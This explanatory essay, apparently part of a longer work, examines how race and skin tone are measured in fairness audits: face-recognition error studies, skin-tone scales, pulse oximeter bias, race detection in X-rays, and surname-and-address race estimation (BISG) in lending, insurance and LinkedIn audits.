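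Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM, one of the companies tested, later changed the skin tone in photographs digitally. Their paper, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), concluded that skin tone did not drive the errors. They suspected differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. IBM had an interest in the result, and recolouring a good photograph does not recreate the detail a camera loses when it underexposes a dark face. But the experiment changed skin tone while leaving the rest of the face alone, which *Gender Shades* could not do. *Gender Shades* is therefore strong evidence that the products failed darker-skinned women more often, but weaker evidence that skin tone was the reason.

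### Four ways to measure skin tone

The six skin types in *Gender Shades* come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. Dermatologists introduced the scale in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for White patients, and added two types for darker skin in 1988. Three of the six types can apply to people usually seen as White, which leaves few types for everyone else.

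The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the Monk scale, which Google released. It has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Google in which participants found that the Monk scale represented their own skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale. This is a good reason to use it when people describe themselves, but raters must also be able to agree on which shade a photograph shows.

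Evidence is mixed on whether annotators can label skin tone consistently. In *TrueSkin* (2025), Lu had six annotators label photographs taken in varied lighting. They reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30 per cent of the images using the Monk scale and an older scale with 36 shades. Lu switched to six tones with names such as "tan" and "pale", and kept only images on which at least four annotators agreed. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann and colleagues, 2023) was more encouraging. It found that annotators could use the Monk scale much as an expert did, though annotators from different parts of the world differed systematically. Exact agreement is also a demanding standard for a scale with ten shades. Raters who choose neighbouring shades disagree only slightly, and an analyst can average their answers, which is impossible with "Black" and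 "Latino".

Software can avoid raters by calculating skin tone from the colours in an image. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. If a face has a lightness of 65 and a b\* of 15, the angle is arctan((65 − 50)/15), or 45 degrees. If dimmer light lowers the lightness to 57 and leaves b\* unchanged, the angle falls to about 25 degrees. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) classifies angles from 30 to 55 degrees as medium and lower angles as dark, so the dimmer light would move this person from medium to dark.

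The angle also ignores redness. Hue-based measures add it through a\*, which runs from green to red:

hue = arctan(b\* / a\*)

Two people with equally light skin can have different hues, one redder and one yellower. Cabanas and colleagues grouped faces by lightness, with an extra rule that used hue and other colour values to move brown skin in bright light into the dark group. They tested emotion-recognition software with both this method and the typology angle. The two methods put different people in the dark group. When the software labelled a face in that group as surprised, it was right 83 per cent of the time with groups based on the angle and 12 per cent with groups based on lightness and hue.

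Cabanas and colleagues conclude that their own method gives more consistent groups. The figures for dark skin cannot support this, because their method found only 52 dark-skinned faces among 2,864 test images, spread over eight emotions, so a few faces could account for most of the difference. Their comparison is better evidence that the choice of skin measure can change an audit's results, and that no measure can make up for a test set with almost no dark-skinned people.

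### Can a photograph show how dark someone's skin is?

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues checked photographs against a physical measurement of skin colour. They pressed a colour meter, which shines a standard light on the skin, against the cheekbones of 181 Black and 164 White volunteers in Maryland. They also had photographs of the same people taken by nine cameras on the day of the test and by various other devices over the previous years.

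The lightness of one person's face varied by an average of 38 or 39 points from photograph to photograph, although all the pictures came from one building with standard office lighting. The average difference between the Black and White volunteers was only 13 points. Lightness in these photographs correlated at 0.45 with the meter's readings. Adjusting for the camera and using only pictures from the same day raised the correlation to 0.78. With a single camera and a correction based on a plain grey background, it reached 0.92. A photograph can therefore measure skin tone well, but only if the photographer controlled the conditions, which is rarely true of pictures collected from the web.

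The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type by choosing a description of how their skin reacted to the sun. Their answers explained 48 per cent of the variation in the meter readings, while self-identified race explained 72 per cent. Within each racial group, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to skin tone. Howard and colleagues advise against using the Fitzpatrick scale to test image systems.

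Their comparison favours race somewhat, because everyone in the sample was Black or White. Race would probably predict skin tone less well in a sample with many Latino or South Asian people. *Gender Shades* also used a dermatologist's ratings of photographs rather than people's own answers about sunburn. Howard and colleagues object that such ratings are not really Fitzpatrick types, and that they are subject to all the problems lighting causes in photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru had expected some errors, and merged the six types into two groups partly so that a rating one step too high or low would usually still put a person in the right group.

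Skin-tone labels from general-purpose AI models often differ from those of annotators. Lu asked five multimodal models, which accept both images and text, to describe people's skin tone in a word. Their answers matched the annotators' labels for 40 to 49 per cent of images, compared with 25 per cent for the typology angle and about 17 per cent expected from random guessing among six tones. A model trained on the dataset reached 74 per cent. But an image generator produced about three-quarters of the 7,299 images, so most showed no real person whose skin could be measured. The scores therefore measure agreement with the annotators, whose labels might differ from a colour meter's readings.

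### Race labels in face datasets

Race, like skin tone, is difficult to judge from pictures. Most large face datasets consist of photographs from the web, and nobody asked the people in them how they identify. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman and colleagues examined 92 image databases and found that their creators rarely explained how they had defined race or how annotators had assigned it. Khan and Fu draw on this work in *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) and describe the typical label as a race that an annotator ascribed to a face by looking at it. The labels in such datasets therefore record appearance-based observed race.

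Auditors could at least compare results across datasets if annotators' guesses followed one shared standard. Khan and Fu tested whether they did, using four face datasets that all had the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier to predict the labels in each dataset, expecting it to learn the annotators' unwritten rules, and gave the same faces to all four classifiers. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90 per cent of the labels in BFW but only 64 per cent of those in the FairFace dataset.

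Khan and Fu measured agreement among the four with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They also collected small sets of photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from the region each category is supposed to cover.

| Category | Agreement on faces with this label (κ) | Group with more agreement (κ) | Group with less agreement (κ) |
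|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| East Asian | 0.73 | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |

Khan and Fu argue that the datasets encode stereotypes. On this view, the classifiers agree about Black faces because the datasets contain a narrow range of them, and their predictions are less certain for Ethiopian faces. The low agreement on White faces contrasts with American surveys, in which interviewers and respondents nearly always agree about who is White. The datasets include faces from many countries, and none of their four categories clearly fits people from the Middle East or North Africa.

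Some of the disagreement could come from the photographs rather than the annotators. To examine this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same dataset usually agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, even with only a third of the training data. Small samples are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. But the three parts of a dataset also share a source of photographs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of different ideas of race from those of different kinds of picture. The ethnic groups had between 27 and 49 photographs each, enough to suggest a pattern but too few for precise estimates.

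A company that removes a performance gap between faces labeled "Black" and "White" in one dataset may find the gap again in another, because the two datasets apply those labels to different people. The company may also never test its program on people who don't fit the annotators' idea of any category.

### Does skin tone explain errors in face recognition?

Face recognition software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In a false non-match, the software fails to recognise someone, as when a phone will not unlock for its owner. In a false match, it mistakes two people for the same person, which can lead police to the wrong suspect. The evidence suggests that skin tone has more to do with false non-matches than with false matches.

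Howard and colleagues review one study on each side. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook and colleagues measured how much light volunteers' faces reflected. Face recognition systems were worse at matching Black volunteers to their own earlier photographs, and low skin reflectance explained this better than race did. The effect varied between cameras, which suggests better equipment could remove much of it. In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* (2020), Krishnapriya and colleagues found more false matches among African Americans than among White people, but skin tone estimated from the photographs did not explain the difference.

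The second result depends on those estimates, and Howard and colleagues used a simulation to show how badly noisy estimates can mislead. They invented a similarity score for each of their 345 volunteers:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × skin lightness + random noise

The researchers used the colour meter's reading for lightness and put age and lightness on a common scale. Race had no effect on the score. They then treated the formula as unknown and used a standard procedure, based on the Akaike information criterion, to select which variables to keep, repeating this 1,000 times on resampled data. With the meter readings, the procedure kept lightness 97 per cent of the time and wrongly kept race 17 per cent of the time, which is about how often this criterion admits an irrelevant variable by chance. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it kept lightness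 29 per cent of the time and race 99.6 per cent of the time.

The analysis attributed the effect to race because race predicted the volunteers' real skin tone better than the photographs did. A study that tests both variables can therefore find that race matters and skin tone doesn't, even when the opposite is true. But Howard and colleagues built skin tone into their simulation as the cause, so the simulation cannot show that Krishnapriya and colleagues were wrong.

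Other evidence suggests that false matches depend on more than skin tone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested nearly 200 algorithms for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report on demographic effects (2019). Many produced far more false matches among people born in East Asia than among people born in eastern Europe, although people in both regions tend to have fairly light skin. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem. Skin tone alone could not explain this pattern, which could result from differences in training data.

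*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) suggests how such errors arise. Five commercial algorithms gave two different people higher similarity scores if they shared a race and gender. The algorithms apparently use features that people of the same race tend to share, so they have more trouble telling those people apart. Most of the variation in the scores was unrelated to race or gender, so developers could probably make the algorithms rely less on these features. Iris recognition already avoids them, even though software can detect race and gender from the area around the eye. An audit by skin tone alone would be a poor test for this problem, because the shared features may include the shape of the face as well as its colour.

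Skin tone is a better guide than race when software responds directly to brightness, because the race a person identifies with is then relevant only as a clue to their skin tone. Some governments let people upload passport photographs through applications that first check the image quality. Kabbani and colleagues tested the checks in an international standard on faces they had labelled with the Monk skin tone scale. The overall quality score and most individual checks varied little with skin tone, but the checks on the face's average brightness and its range of light and dark tended to give lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people.

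One possible way to address this cause is to check exposure on the white of the eye, which is a similar colour in everyone. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method and reports that it identified photographs likely to cause recognition errors about as well as checks on the skin did. The darker-skinned group contained only 17 people, so the method needs a larger trial.

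### Newer datasets and newer models

A dataset that records both ancestry and skin tone could help separate their effects. The most ambitious so far is FHIBE, which Sony's AI researchers released in 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, as Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and other demographic details, so nobody had to guess these from a face. Xiang and colleagues argue that such guesses can entrench stereotypes, distress the people concerned and invalidate later results.

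FHIBE records regions of ancestry instead of race. According to the dataset's supplementary information, participants choose one or more regions, such as Africa or Asia, and can add a subregion such as Eastern Africa. This avoids applying American racial categories to people in 81 countries. However, researchers cannot use the dataset to directly answer questions about Black Americans, because "Africa" includes Egyptians, and a Black American might choose Africa, the Americas or both.

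*FHIBE*, the researchers' summary of their image dataset, reports that image models tended to do better on people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. Separating skin tone from ancestry will be hard, because dividing the images by age, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. Only about 4 per cent of the images come from Europe. The dataset can show that a model fails some people more than others, but analysts will often have to merge groups before they can investigate why.

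Many older systems performed worst on darker-skinned groups, but multimodal models may perform worst on different groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine small open-source models by showing them pairs of faces and asking how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both were the same person. It excluded one model that returned only two different scores. For the other eight, it compared equal error rates across demographic groups. The equal error rate is the error rate at the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On the IJB-C dataset, five of the eight models had their highest rate for White people.

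The groups with the most errors changed with the dataset and the model, so this result does not mean that the problem has reversed. Gaps in false matches between ethnic groups were also larger on a second dataset, RFW. Some models were close to guessing, and a model can look fair because it performs badly for every group. Even the best had an equal error rate of 5 per cent on IJB-C and 29 per cent on RFW, so none came near the accuracy of specialised systems. The researchers assigned the ethnicity labels for IJB-C themselves, and had about 5,000 comparisons between White faces but only 670 between African ones. The study did not measure skin tone, so it cannot show what caused any of the gaps. It is most useful as a warning against assuming that every new system will perform worst on the same groups as the systems tested in *Gender Shades*.

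### Why phenotype cannot replace race

Hanna and colleagues welcome the move towards phenotype in image research but warn against treating it as a complete solution or equating it with race. A computer vision system can detect only how people look, so observed race and phenotype are almost the same in its case, though they remain distinct for the people it affects. Hanna and colleagues also worry about measuring faces in ever more detail, because scientists once used the shapes of heads and faces to rank races and infer character. A dataset of facial proportions could encourage developers to try this again.

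The difference between race and skin tone matters when an audit covers how people use a system as well as how accurate it is. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of American police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. Suppose that a program makes one false match in every 1,000 searches, regardless of skin tone or race. If police run 20 searches for every 1,000 Black residents and 10 for every 1,000 White residents, Black residents will face twice as many false matches per person. A test by skin tone would correctly show that the program works equally well for everyone, but it would miss this disparity, which comes from whom the police choose to search.

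### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures how much of each comes out. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two colours in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can make the device read too high. This is dangerous because a patient who needs oxygen can appear not to need it.

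*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), the study that brought the problem to wide attention, grouped patients by race. Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings between 92 and 96 per cent, which usually cause little alarm, with blood tests taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood test showed a saturation below 88 per cent for 11.7 per cent of these readings in Black patients and 3.6 per cent in White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

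These figures use race as a proxy for skin tone because hospital records seldom include skin tone. Gudelunas and colleagues measured the effect more directly in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry in Darkly Pigmented Skin* (2024). They lowered the oxygen levels of 146 healthy volunteers and grouped them by Fitzpatrick type. When blood flow in the finger was weak, two widely used oximeters missed low oxygen in the same way in 1.1 per cent of cases for light skin, 8.2 per cent for medium skin and 21.1 per cent for dark skin.

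The laboratory and hospital percentages are not directly comparable, because hospital patients differ in how ill they are and the volunteers' oxygen was deliberately lowered. But the laboratory study gives much better evidence about the cause. It took blood samples and readings together, ruled out most differences in illness, and found that the combination of poor blood flow and dark skin made the errors worse. A race column records neither blood flow nor skin colour. The study still relied on the Fitzpatrick scale, which Howard and colleagues found to be a weak guide to skin colour. A colour meter on the finger would have been better.

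If skin tone causes the error, grouping patients by race should understate its effect under the misclassification rule, because some Black patients have fairly light skin. An analysis of Black and White patients would also leave out dark-skinned patients from southern India, who face the same risk. Mistakes in hospitals' race records could shrink the measured gap further.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards measuring skin. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy people, of whom at least two, or 15 per cent if that was more, should have dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement that recommended at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of the Monk scale. The draft also called for measuring the individual typology angle with an instrument. The combination makes sense, because a rater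 with a colour chart can recruit a varied group quickly, and an instrument in contact with the skin avoids the lighting problems that make the angle unreliable in photographs. FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and manufacturers can propose other methods.

Race remains useful for showing whom the errors harm. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that, among patients with COVID-19, overestimated oxygen levels were associated with delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. Whether a bad reading harms a patient also depends on the hospital, the age of its devices and whether staff listen when the patient complains of breathlessness. To correct a device, its manufacturer should test it by skin tone. A hospital also needs to know its patients' race to check whether they receive equal care.

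### Race in X-rays

X-rays, by contrast, do not show skin tone but do contain information about race. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC). For the label "Black", this is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random Black patient than to a random patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On chest X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from them.

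Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the models were using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diseases listed for each patient with 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The models still worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. The researchers found no single feature that developers could delete.

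A model's ability to predict race from chest X-rays is not evidence that races are biologically distinct. The model needs only some pattern that differs on average between the groups in its data, and that pattern may come from how hospitals take the images. *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that changes in an image's contrast and field of view altered the race that models predicted. Such technical differences could explain part of the models' success, though probably not all of it.

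A model that can predict race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. In a separate study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on chest X-rays wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Together, the two findings make it unsafe to assume that a system treats patients equally just because it was not given their race. They do not establish that the models' ability to detect race causes the missed diagnoses, since hospitals may also have recorded some patients' illnesses less accurately.

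Skin tone would be a poor choice for auditing these systems because any link between it and their errors would be indirect, through ancestry, unequal health care or the hospitals where people are treated. Patients' self-reported race is closer to the inequality in question, and Gichoya and colleagues showed that the models could predict it. A hospital could add skin tone readings if it suspected that an earlier device, such as an oximeter, had affected which patients staff sent for an X-ray.

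## What do estimates of race from names and addresses measure?

Organisations that want to audit their decisions often have no data on race. American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, but the law generally stops lenders from collecting it for credit cards, car loans and student loans. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, explain that the restriction was meant to prevent deliberate discrimination. It also leaves regulators without the data they need to find discrimination. Health plans lack race data for most members, partly because collecting it is expensive and some people fear how a plan would use it. Most states, including California, do not ask for race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026).

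Many organisations use proxy race, or race estimated from other data, usually a surname and an address. In the best-known American case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in 2013 to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over the prices minority borrowers paid for car loans. Republican staff on a congressional committee called the method "junk science".

### From a surname and an address to a probability

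The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study unequal health care. It uses two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

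In this formula, r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the final probabilities total 1.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are White, 35 per cent are Black and 5 per cent are Hispanic. The table shows the probability that someone with this surname in an invented neighbourhood belongs to each group.

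| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Members of the group living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Product | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total (8.4) | 14% | 83% | 2% |

The surname alone suggested a White person, but the address made "Black" much more likely. If the same person moved to an area that is home to 6 of every 100,000 White Americans, 2 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 Hispanic Americans, the estimate would change to 80 per cent White, 16 per cent Black and 4 per cent Hispanic, even though the person's race would be the same.

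BISG assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group, so once you know that someone is Asian, for example, knowing their surname doesn't help you predict where they live. This is often false, because relatives with the same surname may live near one another, and the Asian category combines nationalities with different surnames and neighbourhoods.

Estimates based on surnames can also go wrong when a woman takes her husband's surname, because the name is then a clue to his race rather than hers. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that the error depends on how common such surnames are, how much they lower the estimated chance that a woman belongs to her own group, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women in the group. Suppose that 20 per cent of Asian women in a dataset have the surname of a husband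 of another race. BISG gives them a 10 per cent chance of being Asian on average, and gives other Asian women 80 per cent. If a lender approves 80 per cent of the women with such surnames and 70 per cent of the others, the true approval rate for Asian women is 72 per cent. Weighting each woman by her estimated chance of being Asian gives 70.3 per cent, without counting women of other races whom BISG takes for Asian.

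The method also has little information about the roughly 10 per cent of Americans whose surnames are missing from the census table. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) notes that standard BISG starts from the racial make-up of the whole country for these people, and proposes predicting race from the name itself instead. Few countries have a table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version of BISG that needs only lists of names associated with each group.

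### Which dimension of race does BISG estimate?

BISG estimates self-classification, because the census figures it uses come from the boxes people tick, or that someone in their household ticks for them. An 83 per cent probability of being Black means that, if the assumptions hold, about 83 in every 100 people with that surname and address would be recorded as Black on a census form. A lender or police officer might take a different number of them to be Black.

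Raquel, the Dominican woman whom strangers see as White, identifies as Black. If she has a Spanish surname and lives among other Dominicans, BISG will probably classify her as Hispanic. That may match a box she would tick on a form, but it matches neither her own sense of her race nor what strangers see.

Even when an employer has only a name and address, their guess may differ from the BISG estimate. If 60 per cent of the people with a surname are White, every employer might still assume that an applicant with that name is White. To estimate perceived race from names, researchers need to ask people what race they perceive, as Gaddis did.

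This matters for the Ally case because the bank made its loans through car dealers, who could usually see the buyer. If dealers charged people more because of how they looked, the relevant variable was observed race, but the regulator had estimates of self-classification. By the misclassification rule, this mismatch alone would tend to make the gap look too small. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites a study of loan approvals in which estimated race gave smaller disparities than race judged from images. The mismatch could explain that result, but so could ordinary errors in the estimates.

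### Labels or weights?

An auditor with a list of probabilities can use them in two ways. Thresholding gives a person a racial label if one probability is high enough, and drops everyone else. Weighting counts each person partly in every group. If yᵢ is 1 when the lender approves person i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the person's probability of belonging to a group, the weighted approval rate for the group is:

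Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Earlier mortgage studies had found that using estimated race tended to exaggerate disparities. To explain why, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagined a city with a rich neighbourhood of 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged residents, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. Estimating race from address alone, with a 50 per cent threshold, labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood "advantaged" and everyone in the poor one "disadvantaged".

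The first two rows of the table are their examples. The third row and the weighted figures apply the same formulas.

| How the lender decides | True gap (points) | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants in the rich area, 20% and 30% in the poor area | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
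| Approves 80% of advantaged and 70% of disadvantaged applicants in the rich area, 30% and 20% in the poor area | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap in all three rows because it compares neighbourhoods rather than races. The 30 disadvantaged people in the rich area, who do relatively well, are counted as advantaged, and the advantaged people in the poor area are counted as disadvantaged.

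Weighting gives the correct gap in the first row, where neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval, but not when their chances differ. In the third row, the lender favours advantaged applicants within each area, and weighting underestimates the gap. This is a problem for a test of discrimination, which is supposed to detect lenders who treat neighbours differently because of their race.

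Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' reported race. The public data leave out surnames, so the researchers estimated race from census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Most applicants lived in tracts where lenders approved White people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third row. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap.

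Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants without one from 6.5 to 63 per cent and made the exaggeration worse. The lower threshold looked better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen elsewhere. Full BISG could produce errors of a different size, but it also relies on address and so has the same weakness.

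BIRDiE, a newer method, tries to correct the weighted estimate by using surnames as an extra source of information about race. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same place and have the same recorded characteristics. A lender who treats applicants differently because of their surnames would break that assumption.

### How much can the data settle?

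In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider two datasets, one linking names and addresses to decisions and the other linking them to race. They prove that, without data linking race to decisions directly, these datasets usually cannot determine the racial gap in decisions, however many people they cover.

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with the same surname and area, 80 are White and 20 are Black. The lender approves 90. If all ten rejected applicants were Black, the approval rates would be 100 per cent for White applicants and 50 per cent for Black applicants, a gap of 50 points. If all ten were White, the rates would be 87.5 and 100 per cent, a gap of 12.5 points the other way. Both splits fit the data equally well, as does every split in between. Weighting assumes just one of them, in which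 the lender approved 90 per cent of each group.

Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. The range shrinks to a single number if the proxies predict race perfectly, if they predict the outcome perfectly, or if the auditor assumes that race and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxies. They consider this last assumption usually unrealistic and call any single estimate "spurious" in some sense.

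A test of the approach used 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000, with county and income as proxies for race. The resulting ranges were wide and contained both the true gap and zero, so an auditor could not have said whether there was any disparity. Adding surnames would probably have narrowed the ranges.

Better proxies for race allowed clearer comparisons in a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The proxies included genetic variants that are correlated with race and also affect the dose a patient needs. Using them, the study established that among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm correctly recommended one less often for Asian patients than for other patients. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

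Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure that depends on a hidden assumption. But a regulator who had to wait for a range that excludes zero might never act, and a lender could benefit from keeping poor data. Dong and Wang point out that corporations and politicians who wanted to weaken the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau attacked its estimates as statistically invalid. The critics' motives do not make the estimates any more valid, though. Outside evidence, such as a sample of borrowers who reported their race, can help an auditor rule out part of the range.

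### Estimated race in a regression

Many audits put race into a regression, a statistical model that compares groups while holding other factors constant. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered tests that could use estimated race this way. Xin and colleagues worked out how treating the estimate as the person's real race affects the results.

Their main result is that the figure for each estimated group is a mixture of the true figures for everyone in it:

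expected figure for people labelled j = Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (true figure for group k)

One study estimated the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records contain self-reported race. It gave each voter the most probable label based on surname, first name and area. About 74 per cent of the voters labelled Black had reported that they were Black, but the method labelled only 65 per cent of self-reported Black voters as Black and 32 per cent as White.

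Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters, first by self-reported race, then accounting only for the mixing of groups, and finally by estimated race.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
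| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mislabelling people's race shrinks the measured gap for Black voters. White people labelled Black lower the Black figure from $2.66 to about $2.08, and people from other groups labelled White raise the White figure by about 37 cents, which leaves a gap of $1.71.

Xin and colleagues also prove that the overall spread between groups cannot grow if the method labels as many people in each group as really belong to it and mistakes between any two groups are equally common in both directions. The method labelled about 140,000 Black voters White and 82,000 White voters Black, though Xin and colleagues describe these errors as comparatively balanced. Even if both conditions held, the gap between two particular groups could grow, because the proof covers only the overall spread.

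The mixing formula also holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to premiums within each self-reported group. The last column shows that they were related. The gap for Black voters was larger by estimated race than the true gap, and it stayed too large after controls for age, gender and neighbourhood poverty, income and unemployment ($2.27 instead of $1.74). The method tends to assign people to the most common group where they live, and premiums also depend on where people live.

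This dataset was especially likely to produce that problem. Its premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they could differ by race only through postcode, age and gender. Real premiums also depend on driving history and other factors, which could weaken the link between the two kinds of error. The study is good evidence that estimated race can either hide or exaggerate a disparity, but the size of the distortion may be different for a real insurer.

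### Measuring fairness without labels at LinkedIn

Only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). For the rest, the company uses BISG with 2010 census figures to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories. It then weights each member's results by these probabilities instead of assigning the member a single label.

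The system divides the information between two teams. One holds the racial probabilities, and the other holds the results of the product under test. It works roughly as follows:

1. The first team randomly changes about 5 per cent of the survey answers, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. It also lowers very high probabilities, which makes survey answers harder to tell apart from estimates.
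2. Both teams encrypt their members' identities in a way that lets them match records without revealing names.
3. The first team calculates weighted totals from the other team's results while those results are still encrypted.
4. The second team decrypts only the group statistics, and the system deletes the data on individuals.

Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two products. In a product that ranks members, they found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, whom they combined into a single group, were unfairly placed in the top six positions. In a product that recommends items, recommendation quality did not differ significantly among the six racial groups.

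These results are only partly reassuring. LinkedIn looks for a disparity by checking whether the groups' confidence intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Weighting can also understate a gap, as it did with mortgages. And local privacy laws require LinkedIn to leave out people in some states, so the people tested may not represent all its American members.

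Airbnb's Project Lighthouse has a similar aim but uses perceived race instead of self-classification. This suits a test of hosts' prejudice, while LinkedIn's use of self-classification is suited to checking whether an algorithm serves people who identify with different groups equally well. If the algorithm had learned from recruiters who reacted to members' photographs, LinkedIn's estimates could miss part of the effect of those reactions.

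### Is it legitimate to estimate someone's race?

A statistically sound estimate may still be objectionable. Dong and Wang distinguish the legitimacy of gender predictions from their validity. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

They argue that every prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree. A wrong guess misgenders someone. Even a correct one treats gender as something others can work out from a face or a name, when the person concerned should have authority over it. Predictions also reinforce ideas about how men and women look, and usually leave no place for non-binary people.

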